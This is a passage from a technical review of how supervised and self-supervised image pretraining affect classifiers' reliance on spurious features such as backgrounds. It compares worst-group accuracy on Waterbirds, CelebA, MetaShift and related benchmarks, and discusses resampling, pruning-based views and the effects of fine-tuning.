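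### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder (MAE) has to infer missing patches from the visible ones, so copying pixels isn't enough. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raises MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. In their linear analysis, though, the benefit depended on the dataset and the size of the masked patches. Masking improved the match between reconstruction and classification on CIFAR-100, but every mask larger than a single pixel made it worse on a set of handwritten Arabic digits.

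Masking could also favour the background. Izmailov and colleagues found that random erasing, which covers a block of each training image with grey, reduced a supervised network's balanced-head accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. They suggest that a block is more likely to hide a whole bird than a whole background. The network also represented the background slightly better than one trained without augmentation, but the difference was within the variation between runs. MAE has to reconstruct what the mask hides, so it may behave differently.

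Direct evidence on masked autoencoders and spurious features is scarce. Izmailov and colleagues included MAE networks among their 78 Waterbirds models and found a link between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy with a balanced head. This suggests that overall accuracy matters more than whether pretraining used masking. As of late 2026, no one appears to have measured how a masked autoencoder's worst-group accuracy changes when its pretraining data contain a controlled spurious correlation.

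Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, offer indirect evidence from ImageNet. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the average effect of patches outside the object's bounding box by the average effect of those inside it. On images that all three networks classified correctly, this ratio was 0.33 for DINO, 0.54 for the supervised network and 0.61 for MAE. On images that at least one network got wrong, the ratios were much closer, at 0.44 for DINO, 0.51 for the supervised network and 0.49 for MAE.

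MAE therefore seems to rely on the surroundings more than DINO does, at least on easy images. But a box can include background, and some surroundings are legitimate evidence. MAE also learns from images with many missing patches, so removing one patch may affect it differently than it affects the other networks.

*Do Objectives Matter OOD?*, a small Stanford project by Tang, compared masked models with two-view methods on photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras. All the networks were pretrained only on ImageNet. With linear heads, the two-view methods were more accurate at new cameras. Each extra point of accuracy at familiar cameras went with 0.94 extra points at new ones for the two-view methods, compared with 0.50 for the masked models. Fine-tuning, which trains the whole network on the labelled photographs, largely closed this gap by making the masked models more accurate and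 the two-view models less accurate.

The project included only five masked models and didn't control how strongly each camera's background correlated with the species. Still, the gain from fine-tuning fits Balestriero and LeCun's observation that MAE's ImageNet accuracy rises from about 70% with a frozen backbone to 84% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may be necessary to make good use of a masked autoencoder, but when the labelled data are biased, it also trains the backbone on labels that the spurious feature predicts.

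## Minority-group accuracy after pretraining on the same biased data

ImageNet contains many animals against many backgrounds, so networks pretrained on it can't be used to test what happens when a network learns from biased images alone. Hamidieh and colleagues instead trained SimCLR and SimSiam from random weights on five biased datasets, then fitted a balanced head to each frozen backbone. On four of the five datasets, a supervised backbone gave better accuracy on the worst group.

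### Five biased datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy with the balanced head.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | SimCLR | SimSiam | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 76.7% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | Which of two sets a digit belongs to | Colour of the digit | 81.7% | 80.7% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 45.5% | 42.3% | 83.5% |
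| Spurious CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of object | Colour of lines drawn on the image | 36.5% | 43.4% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land | 43.8% | 48.3% | 41.1% |

The supervised backbone beats the better of the two self-supervised methods by 4 points on CelebA, 13 on coloured MNIST, 36 on Spurious CIFAR-10 and 38 on MetaShift, but trails it by 7 on Waterbirds. Relying on the spurious feature doesn't help a head trained on balanced data, so the low scores probably come from the backbones.

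Shi and colleagues' results on coloured shapes give some reason to expect this. Self-supervised backbones had an advantage there only when the correlation was complete, and these datasets contain some conflicting images. But those backbones also represented shape almost perfectly below r = 1. With harder images, self-supervised learning can evidently fall well behind supervised learning even when the correlation is incomplete.

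### Datasets that taught the backbones very little

The Waterbirds row is weak evidence for any method. A classifier that guesses between the two classes has a true accuracy of about 50% in every group, so the lowest of its four measured accuracies will usually fall somewhat below 50%. The difference between 41.1% and 48.3% could therefore appear even if all the backbones' features are nearly useless for classifying birds.

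Average accuracy supports this reading. On both Waterbirds and MetaShift, the self-supervised backbones were close to chance on average as well as on the worst group. In an earlier workshop version of the work, *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations* (2022), a linear classifier on SimSiam's Waterbirds features identified the background in 87.4% of images but the bird type in only 56.2%, so the features held little information about the birds.

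Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, while self-supervised methods usually train on hundreds of thousands or more. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge the small datasets as a limitation. With so few images, a backbone might fail to learn bird shapes even if the backgrounds were random. Pretraining the same methods on an equally small set without the correlation between birds and backgrounds would settle this. If accuracy on birds stayed near 56%, the spurious feature would not be the cause.

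The other three datasets are more informative. SimSiam reached 43.4% on Spurious CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so it had learned a good deal about the objects, though far less than the supervised network. Of the four gaps that favour supervised learning, the smallest is on CelebA, which has about 200,000 images. This is consistent with a shortage of data causing the larger gaps, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

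The results also changed greatly between the 2022 and 2024 versions of the work. SimSiam's worst-group accuracy rose from 37.6% to 80.7% on coloured MNIST, from 27.6% to 42.3% on MetaShift, and from 36.2% to 43.4% on Spurious CIFAR-10. Changes to the datasets may explain some of this, but a 43-point difference on coloured MNIST with the same method suggests that training choices matter at least as much as the choice between the two self-supervised losses.

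### Did the supervised backbones start from random weights?

The comparison is fair only if all the backbones started from the same weights, because the starting weights can change which features a network relies on. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives an example from a task where the animal's colour was correlated with whether it was a cat or a dog. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on colour, while the same network starting from ImageNet weights relied more on the kind of animal.

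Hamidieh and colleagues say that supervised training used the "same encoder model", which specifies the architecture but not the starting weights. On Waterbirds, the supervised backbone almost certainly started from random weights, because it reached 41.1% on the worst group, while Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% from an ImageNet backbone that had never been trained on Waterbirds.

The one win for self-supervised learning seems to be over a weak baseline. For comparison, Chew and Wang's ResNet-18, trained on Waterbirds from random weights, reached 73.3% on the minority groups with a balanced head, though this figure combines both minority groups and can hide a lower score on one of them.

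The MetaShift result is harder to explain. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports that ResNet-50 networks starting from ImageNet weights reached 61.3% on the worst MetaShift group with ordinary supervised training and 72.8% with Deep Feature Reweighting. It would be surprising if a network trained from random weights on a small dataset reached 83.5%. The two papers may use different versions of MetaShift, which would explain some of the difference, but the supervised network may also have started from ImageNet weights. The 38-point gap is therefore the least reliable number in the table. The coloured MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10 results are a better basis for the conclusion, since ImageNet weights would help less with digits and very small images.

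### Spurious connectivity

Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the augmentations are partly responsible. Crops of a waterbird on a lake and a landbird on a lake may both contain mostly lake. If augmentation often makes two images hard to tell apart, a two-view method will tend to give them similar representations.

Spurious connectivity is the chance that augmentation makes images from different classes look alike when they share the spurious feature. On Waterbirds it was 25.3%, compared with 11.2% for images with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds. The usual augmentations were therefore more than twice as likely to make two images look alike when they shared only the background as when they shared only the kind of bird.

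A small model shows what follows. Write the class as y and the spurious attribute as a, each +1 or −1, and suppose that the four groups are equally large. Take a view and choose a second view at random from those that augmentation makes easy to confuse with it. The symbols in Hamidieh and colleagues' own derivation change meaning partway through, so each has one fixed meaning here. The second view comes from

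- the same group with probability ρ
- the group that shares only the attribute with probability α
- the group that shares only the class with probability β
- the group that shares neither with probability γ.

If the first view has a = +1, the average attribute of the second view is

ρ × (+1) + α × (+1) + β × (−1) + γ × (−1) = ρ + α − β − γ.

If the first view has a = −1, the answer is the same with the opposite sign. Averaging over confusable views therefore multiplies the attribute by ρ + α − β − γ. This makes the attribute an eigenvector of the 4 × 4 table of probabilities, with that number as its eigenvalue. The same calculation gives

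- ρ + β − α − γ for the class
- ρ + γ − α − β for the product ya.

The eigenvalue plays the same role as stability in Luthra and colleagues' analysis, so a network with limited capacity keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The attribute's eigenvalue exceeds the class's by 2(α − β), so the network keeps the attribute direction before the class direction whenever α is greater than β, which is the pattern Hamidieh and colleagues measured on Waterbirds.

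Here are two invented cases, both with ρ = 0.60 and γ = 0.05.

| Direction | α = 0.25, β = 0.10 | α = 0.10, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Class | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first case, a network that can represent only one direction keeps the background. Waterbirds and landbirds on the same background then have the same representation, so any fixed rule classifies one group correctly and the other incorrectly. A balanced head can't do better than 50% on average, and at least one group gets 0% accuracy unless the head guesses at random.

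If the network has room for two directions, it encodes the class as well as the background, and a balanced head can classify every image correctly. Encoding the background first is therefore harmful only if it leaves no room for the class. Real backbones have hundreds of outputs, but they must also encode many other properties of a photograph.

### The effect of unequal groups

The model has groups of equal size, unlike a biased dataset. We can include the correlation by multiplying each probability by the size of the second view's group, then rescaling the four probabilities so they add up to 1 again. When bird and background agree in most images, they no longer form separate directions. The first direction is mostly background with a little of the class mixed in, and the second contains the information needed to tell bird and background apart. The first case from the table then gives these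 stabilities.

| Agreement p | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 0.84 | 0.01 |

As the correlation rises, the first direction changes little, while the second almost disappears. At 95% agreement, nearly any other stable property of the photographs, such as the lighting, would replace the second direction in the representation. If the network keeps only the first direction, no threshold on it classifies all four groups correctly, so a balanced head still fails on at least one group.

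This is one way self-supervised learning can lose the core feature without using labels. The model treats all the images in a group as interchangeable and assumes perfect training, so it can't predict an accuracy for SimCLR or SimSiam. But it is consistent with the Waterbirds result, where the backbone represented the background well and the bird hardly at all.

### Resampling before pretraining

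In supervised learning, equalising group sizes is a simple and often effective remedy. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this before self-supervised pretraining, either by removing images from the larger groups or by repeating images from the smaller ones. The workshop version of their paper reports worst-group accuracy for SimSiam, again with a balanced head.

| Dataset | Original data | Larger groups reduced | Smaller groups repeated |
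|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 37.6% | 35.2% | 43.7% |
| MetaShift | 27.6% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 28.8% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 48.0% | 50.5% | 46.7% |

Only two of the eight attempts helped. On Spurious CIFAR-10, repeating images raised a linear classifier's accuracy on the spurious feature, the colour of the lines, from 52.0% to 70.7% and lowered its average accuracy on the objects from 60.3% to 53.6%.

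In the 2024 version, published at ICLR, Hamidieh and colleagues also conclude that resampling doesn't consistently help. Their resampling results list the coloured MNIST baseline as 75.4%, a misprint for the 80.7% in the first table of this section. Comparing a resampled backbone with 75.4% would overstate the benefit by 5.3 points.

Dataset size explains some of the failure. The smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so cutting every group to that size leaves 224 images for pretraining. Repeating images from the smaller groups keeps all the data, but the network then sees each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land, which makes the 56 images easy to memorise.

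The four-group model suggests a further reason. Resampling to equalise the groups weakens the correlation and raises the stability of the second direction from 0.07 to 0.40, which should help a network with enough capacity to learn it. But the background is still the most stable direction, at 0.70, and remains a shortcut, because α and β depend on the augmentations and not on group sizes.

### Sampling by learning speed

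A gentler form of resampling has worked on larger datasets. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* that SimCLR learned to match two views of an image more slowly when the image conflicted with the spurious correlation. They used this difference in speed to identify such images without group labels.

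After a few warm-up passes through the data, their method records the similarity s between the two views of each image, averaged over recent passes. It then samples each image in proportion to

s* − γ(s − s*),

with negative values set to zero. Here s* is a threshold near the low end of the similarities, and γ (unrelated to the γ in the four-group model) controls how strongly the method favours slow images. With s* = 0.6 and γ = 2, an image with a similarity of 0.5 has a weight of 0.8, and one with a similarity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2. The network therefore sees the first image four times as often.

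Zhu and colleagues tested this on corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each kind of object usually appears with its own type of image noise. The table gives accuracy on test images where object and noise are unrelated. Barlow Twins is a two-view method that discourages its output features from duplicating one another.

| Method | 95% aligned, ordinary → speed-aware | 99.5% aligned, ordinary → speed-aware |
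|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1% → 48.0% | 23.0% → 24.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% → 51.5% | 22.1% → 25.1% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% → 24.0% | 13.5% → 14.7% |
| DINO | 52.8% → 54.7% | 30.3% → 32.9% |

The new sampling improved every method, but only by 1 to 4 points, far less than the differences between methods. At 95%, DINO beat SimSiam by more than 30 points. Every method remained much worse at 99.5% than at 95%.

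Zhu and colleagues used source heads, so part of the loss at 99.5% must come from the head. They also found evidence that the backbone changed, since the less prominent directions of SimCLR's representation shrank faster at 99.5% than at 95%. The second direction in the four-group model behaves the same way. Speed-aware sampling slowed the shrinkage.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their speed-aware version of SimCLR did better than Just Train Twice (JTT), a supervised method that trains one network, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on them. Their JTT figures appear to be in reverse order, because as printed they show JTT improving as the correlation grows. In the more plausible order, speed-aware SimCLR is ahead at 95% correlation (48.0% against 42.2%), but JTT is slightly ahead at 99.5% (24.7% against 24.2%). This is one of the few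 comparisons in which a backbone pretrained without labels matches or beats a supervised method designed for biased data. It does so without a balanced head, although it is unclear how similar the networks were.

The gains were smaller on real photographs. In CelebA, the share of blond men correctly classified as blond rose from 37.2% to 38.9%. Zhu and colleagues also adapted the method to a masked autoencoder by comparing two masked copies of each image, which also improved hair classification for men. They left out Waterbirds because it has too little data for self-supervised methods, which is another reason to discount the Waterbirds results above.

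### LateTVG

Hamidieh and colleagues' own remedy changes the network instead of the data. They had found that information about the spurious feature of coloured MNIST fell in the middle layers of a SimSiam network and rose again in the last ones. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Spurious Correlations*, another workshop version, describes spurious information as disproportionately concentrated in the later layers.

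They named the method LateTVG, for late-layer transformation-based view generation. With SimSiam it works like this:

1. Make two augmented views of an image, as usual.
2. Copy the current encoder. In every layer after a chosen depth, set the smallest weights of the copy to zero. This is called pruning.
3. Pass the first view through the ordinary encoder and the second through the pruned copy.
4. Train the ordinary encoder to match the pruned copy's output, with the stop-gradient operation applied to the copy.
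5. Make a new pruned copy from the updated encoder and continue.
6. After training, keep the ordinary encoder.

LateTVG makes the usual changes to the image but also removes small weights from the network's late layers during training, which favours features that remain without those weights. If the weights are used mostly for the spurious feature or for memorising rare images, the network should come to depend less on either.

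The workshop version gives worst-group accuracies for several levels of pruning. These are the best for each dataset.

| Dataset | SimSiam | SimSiam with LateTVG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 37.6% | 50.0% | +12.4 |
| MetaShift | 27.7% | 20.3% | −7.4 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 45.8% | +9.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.0% | 52.3% | +4.3 |

The 2024 version also reports better results than its baselines on several benchmarks. The gain on Spurious CIFAR-10 is the most convincing in the table because average accuracy rose too, from 60.4% to 66.9%. On Waterbirds, LateTVG made accuracy more equal across groups but did little to improve bird classification or remove background information. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 56.2% to 55.6%, and a linear classifier could still identify the background in 86.5% of images.

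Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that LateTVG fails on MetaShift because indoor and outdoor scenes are harder to tell apart than cats and dogs. LateTVG relies on the spurious feature being easier to distinguish, which is difficult to check without labels for both features.

Pretraining with LateTVG uses no labels, but choosing how much to prune and from which layer requires them. In the workshop version, Hamidieh and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. Someone with such images could also use them to train a balanced head, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, or add them to a supervised training set. On Spurious CIFAR-10, LateTVG's gains still leave it more than 30 points below the supervised backbone's 79.6%, though the two figures come from different versions of the experiment.

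### Supervised and label-free training compared again in 2026

As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the five-dataset comparison from random weights. The closest new test is by Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained supervised and label-free backbones on Waterbirds and CelebA, froze them, and fitted a logistic regression. Every backbone was a ResNet-18 initialized with ImageNet weights, so the test measures the effect of further training on biased images.

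The measure of unfairness, equalized odds, compares how often the classifier gives a particular answer for images of the same class with different spurious features. If it recognised 90% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land, the gap for waterbirds would be 30 percentage points. The CelebA task in the table is to predict whether annotators called a face attractive, with gender as the spurious feature.

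| Training | Waterbirds accuracy | Waterbirds gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8% | 33.8 | 82.4% | 21.4 |
| LeJEPA (label-free) | 60.9% | 71.8 | 75.9% | 50.4 |
| Open World (label-free) | 73.4% | 52.6 | 80.1% | 31.4 |
| Unbiased Open World (uses labels for the spurious feature) | 78.3% | 8.1 | 75.7% | 6.5 |

Without any labels, both self-supervised methods were less accurate and less fair than supervised training. This agrees with Hamidieh and colleagues' main result, although the self-supervised losses and starting weights were different. Some of the gaps may come from the head's training data, which Nicollier and colleagues don't describe balancing.

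The last row shows the effect of using labels for the spurious feature. The Open World method prevents collapse by spreading the representations of all images evenly over a sphere, but images on water can still occupy one side and images on land the other. Unbiased Open World separately spreads each background group over the whole sphere, so an image's position should no longer reveal its background. Nicollier and colleagues proved that if every group matches the target distribution exactly, the representation is independent of the spurious feature.

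Exact independence is too strict a requirement for a strongly biased dataset, because a representation that fully describes the bird can't be independent of a background that usually matches it. Suppose there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. A classifier whose input is independent of the background must answer "waterbird" equally often on water and on land. If it does so half the time, then on water at most 50% of images can be correct "waterbird" answers and at most 5% correct "landbird" answers. The same limit applies on land, so accuracy on the training distribution can't exceed 55%.

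The method is useful in practice because the independence it achieves is far from complete. On a version of coloured MNIST with two background colours, the new training reduced the accuracy of predicting the colour from 100% to 74.0%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing, while digit accuracy stayed at about 96%. Nicollier and colleagues acknowledge that strong correlation makes the two features difficult to separate, and that they have not solved the case of perfect correlation.

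They also trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on CelebA. After 49 passes through the data, it had an accuracy of 72.0% and a gap of 3.2 points. After 200 passes, accuracy had risen to 75.8%, but the gap had grown to 31.7 points. Longer training might well raise the average accuracy of the weak backbones in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, but this result suggests that minority groups may not benefit. Choosing when to stop also requires labels for both the task and the spurious feature.

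Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, tried to reduce reliance on the spurious feature without labels for it. They fitted a model related to the VAE to estimate hidden factors such as the background, then built each training batch from images for which those factors were similarly informative about which views belong together. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 implies that a background shared by the whole batch can't help to match views.

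On Waterbirds, the method raised SimCLR's worst-group accuracy from 19.2% to 24.9% and its average accuracy from 76.2% to 78.0%. Always answering "landbird" would give about the same average accuracy on test images with the same mix of birds as the training set. The worst-group gain of about 6 points is real progress from a very low base, but the result is still far below what supervised backbones achieve with balanced heads in other work.

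Yadav and colleagues changed the views by cutting out the bird in each training image and using an image generator to produce four new backgrounds for it. They then trained a contrastive method to match the same bird across backgrounds. In the four-group model, this raises β and lowers α, which puts the class ahead of the background. After further supervised training with group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they skipped the contrastive stage and used the generated images only for supervised training.

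The contrastive stage added about 3 points to a network already trained with ImageNet weights, varied backgrounds and group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting reached 92.3% in the same comparison without generated images. On MetaShift the full method had a clearer lead, 81.7% against 72.8%. The pipeline also needs the class label to find the animal in each photograph, so its results support choosing better views more than they support training without labels.

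## Pretraining on large general image collections

Most people who build an image classifier download a backbone pretrained on a large general collection and adapt it to their own task, rather than pretraining one on a few thousand biased photographs. A common choice of collection is ImageNet-1K, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, though some newer backbones are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images. Such a backbone may already represent the core feature before it is adapted to the biased data, but it may also have learned correlations from its own pretraining images.

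Neither supervised nor self-supervised pretraining is consistently better in this setting. Supervised backbones do better on birds and on cats and dogs, which ImageNet labels in detail, but SimCLR does better on hair colour. The choice of network and pretraining data often matters more than whether pretraining used labels.

### Frozen ImageNet backbones

Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their comparison with ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on ImageNet, which they froze before fitting linear heads. They also tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. These are the worst-group accuracies:

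| Dataset | SimCLR | SimSiam | Supervised | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 87.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | 85.5% | 86.4% | 85.4% | 88.9% |
| MetaShift | 79.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Waterbirds | 78.8% | 79.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |

After pretraining on ImageNet, SimCLR scores about 35 points higher on Waterbirds and 34 higher on MetaShift than after pretraining on those datasets alone. Some of the gain may come from the larger network, because the earlier backbones for these two datasets were ResNet-18s. On CelebA, both versions used a ResNet-50, and SimCLR still gained 10.5 points from pretraining on ImageNet instead of on the biased faces. ImageNet has more images and different correlations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of too little data from the effect of the spurious feature.

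In the previous section, a supervised backbone supposedly trained on MetaShift alone reached 83.5%. The frozen ImageNet backbone reaches 83.1% on MetaShift here, and Yang and colleagues, who list only 2,276 training images for the dataset, got 82.1% from ordinary supervised training that started from ImageNet weights. It now seems more likely that the 83.5% backbone also started from ImageNet weights, and that this largely explains its 38-point lead over self-supervised learning.

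### ImageNet's animal labels

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include dozens of bird species, more than a hundred dog breeds and several kinds of cat. Supervised pretraining therefore trains a backbone to tell these animals apart, while SimCLR and SimSiam learn from the same photographs without the labels. The supervised lead disappears on tasks involving hair colour or handwritten digits, for which ImageNet has no labels.

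This explanation also accounts for the supervised backbone's weakness on CelebA, because hair colour helps little in predicting ImageNet's classes. A two-view method is more likely to keep such details, though SimCLR's success on hair colour is still a little surprising, because its augmentations distort colour.

This conclusion rests on only four datasets, and some of the gaps are small. Yang and colleagues list 874 test images for MetaShift. If the smallest group makes up 8.6% of them, as it does in the training data, it contains 75 images, and its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. The 3.4-point supervised lead over SimCLR could therefore be chance. The Waterbirds test set is much larger, but results on it vary between research teams. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% from a frozen supervised ResNet-50, almost 4 points more than Hamidieh and colleagues, while the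 supervised lead on Waterbirds is only 5 points.

A direct test would be to remove the animal classes from ImageNet, pretrain a supervised and a self-supervised network on the remaining images, and compare them on Waterbirds again. The nearest evidence comes from ImageNet-21K, a larger version with 14 million images and 21,841 classes, which include many of the species in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues froze a ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network pretrained on this collection, and reached 94.0% with a balanced head. Training the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. The network was also larger and newer than a ResNet-50, so the result can't be attributed to the labels alone.

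### Separating the objective from the network and the data

Comparisons between downloaded backbones often vary several factors at once. Izmailov and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by using a ResNet-50 throughout. They initialized it with either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet-1K using supervised learning, SimCLR, DINO or Barlow Twins. They then trained the whole network on the biased dataset and refitted the final layer on balanced data.

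Supervised pretraining gave the best results across the datasets, but the three label-free methods were highly competitive. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and the FMoW satellite images, and less badly on CelebA. The FMoW result weakens the explanation based on animal labels, since learning dog breeds is no obvious help with satellite images. The CelebA result differs from the comparison using frozen backbones, in which SimCLR beat the supervised backbone by nearly 8 points. Further training on CelebA probably gave the supervised network information about hair that it had not needed for predicting ImageNet's labels.

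Yang and colleagues also varied the network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K. ViT-B is a vision transformer. The two middle columns are both for ordinary fine-tuning on the biased data and differ only in whether the researchers used group labels to choose the training settings.

| Network and pretraining | Fine-tuned, settings chosen with group labels | Fine-tuned, settings chosen without them | Deep Feature Reweighting |
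|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 72.9% | 72.9% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 70.1% | 70.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins | 67.3% | 67.3% | 88.3% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 51.2% | 49.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 63.9% | 63.9% | 90.2% |

With a ResNet-50, the ranking depends on whether researchers use group labels to choose settings. Supervised pretraining leads DINO by 3.6 points if they do and trails it by 5.9 points if they don't. With a ViT-B, DINO leads in every column, by 10 to 15 points. Vision transformers usually need a lot of labelled data for supervised training to work well, so ImageNet-1K may have been too small for the supervised ViT-B.

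The results for larger collections support this. Yang and colleagues also tested supervised ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet-21K and on SWAG, a set of 3.6 billion Instagram photographs labelled with hashtags. When settings were chosen using group labels, worst-group accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning rose from 51.2% with ImageNet-1K to 69.9% with ImageNet-21K and 82.7% with SWAG. With Deep Feature Reweighting, it rose from 80.4% to 87.2% and 87.5%, respectively.

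The gain is over 31 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 7 with a balanced head. Better pretraining would produce this pattern if it made the bird easier to recognise, because a clearer bird feature helps most when it has to outweigh the background.

More pretraining data didn't help every network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K lowered the supervised ResNet-50's score from 76.5% to 74.5% on Waterbirds, and from 59.2% to 51.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues could test only combinations with publicly available weights. None of their DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins backbones used more than ImageNet-1K, so their results don't show whether label-free methods gain as much from larger collections as supervised methods do.

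They conclude that supervised pretraining does better in most of their experiments. For spurious features, however, this conclusion rests mainly on Waterbirds. Across the three image datasets in the pretraining comparison, they measured the association between attribute and label (Cramér's V) as 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.20 for NICO++ (objects in various settings) and 0.03 for CheXpert. Many of the NICO++ scores are round figures such as 30% and 40%, which suggests that its worst groups contain very few test images. CheXpert is difficult mainly because some labels and kinds of patient are rarer than others.

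### Class imbalance

One often-cited result in favour of label-free pretraining concerns class imbalance. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) compares pretraining on balanced and imbalanced collections with the same number of images. Its measure is

accuracy after balanced pretraining − accuracy after imbalanced pretraining.

Self-supervised learning had a smaller gap than supervised learning in every configuration, both on the pretraining task and on new datasets. With a reasonably large number of images, supervised backbones were more accurate on the pretraining task despite their larger gap, while self-supervised ones were more accurate on new datasets.

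Class imbalance and spurious correlation affect a classifier differently. Yang and colleagues separate them by dividing an image x into its core features c and an attribute a, such as the background. The probability of label y is then

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

Class imbalance changes the last factor, and a spurious correlation changes the middle one. Suppose a bird's appearance favours "waterbird" by 10 to 1. If landbirds are nine times as common and backgrounds are unrelated to bird type, the odds of "waterbird" are only 10 to 9 on any background. If the classes are equally large but bird and background agree in 95% of images, the odds are 190 to 1 on water and 10 to 19 on land, so the same bird is labelled a waterbird on water and a landbird on land.

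Adding a constant to the linear head's score can correct for class imbalance, because the imbalance distorts every image's score by the same amount. Correcting for a spurious correlation requires changing the weight on the background. Yang and colleagues found that balancing the data for the classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. Balancing the data for the representation instead lowered the averages by 0.3 and 0.2 points.

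Class imbalance and spurious correlation also differ during label-free pretraining. A rare class gives the network fewer examples to learn from, but no other feature necessarily replaces the features of that class. When the background is spuriously correlated with the bird, it can replace much of the information about the bird, as in the four-group model of the previous section. Robustness to class imbalance is therefore weak evidence of robustness to spurious features.

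### Fine-tuning on biased labels

A frozen backbone keeps whatever it learned in pretraining, but fine-tuning lets the biased labels change it, so the benefits of good pretraining may be lost. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining helps a model handle kinds of image missing from the fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases within those data.

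They begin with logistic regression. Let W be the space spanned by the training inputs and w₀ the initial weights. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

w = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W),

where w* depends only on the training data. Each update is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can't move the weights in a direction that no input has.

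Suppose the inputs record the bird, the background and whether it is night, and every training photograph shows daytime. Training never changes the weight for night, so pretraining can still help with night-time photographs. The weights for bird and background end up at the same values regardless of where they start. Even if pretraining had set the background's weight to zero, training on the biased data would raise it again.

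The theorem gives a different answer when bird and background are completely correlated. Suppose each is coded as +1 or −1, the two agree in every training image, and a few labels are wrong, which ensures that the loss has a minimum. Because bird and background never differ in the training data, the difference between their weights stays at its initial value. That difference is the classifier's score on an image with a bird value of +1 and a background value of −1. If the weights start at 2 for the bird and 0 for the background, the classifier will follow the bird on every conflicting image. If the training data include some conflicting images, training for long enough removes this advantage.

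The theorem assumes fixed inputs, but pretraining a deep network changes the features that its last layer receives. A clearer bird feature would change w* itself. The calculation is therefore only a guide to what might happen in a deep network.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet with four artificial changes between training and test images:

- **Spurious tint:** a colour tint goes with the label in training but not at test time.
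- **Class frequencies:** the classes occur in different proportions at test time.
- **Unseen tint:** the test images have random tints that training lacked.
- **Flipping:** the test images are upside down.

One study fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, CLIP and the supervised AugReg, and compared them with the same type of network trained from scratch. It measured effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues define as accuracy on changed images beyond what accuracy on unchanged images predicts. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness to unseen tints and flipping, but almost none to the spurious tint or changed class frequencies. Varying the strength of the bias didn't change this result.

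Yang and colleagues' 31-point gain from better pretraining data is consistent with this result, because they measured worst-group accuracy rather than effective robustness. A pretrained network can do much better on the worst group because it is more accurate overall, and still have an effective robustness of zero. The higher worst-group accuracy is useful to someone choosing a classifier either way. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues' result suggests that pretraining does not in itself stop a network from using a feature that predicts the fine-tuning labels.

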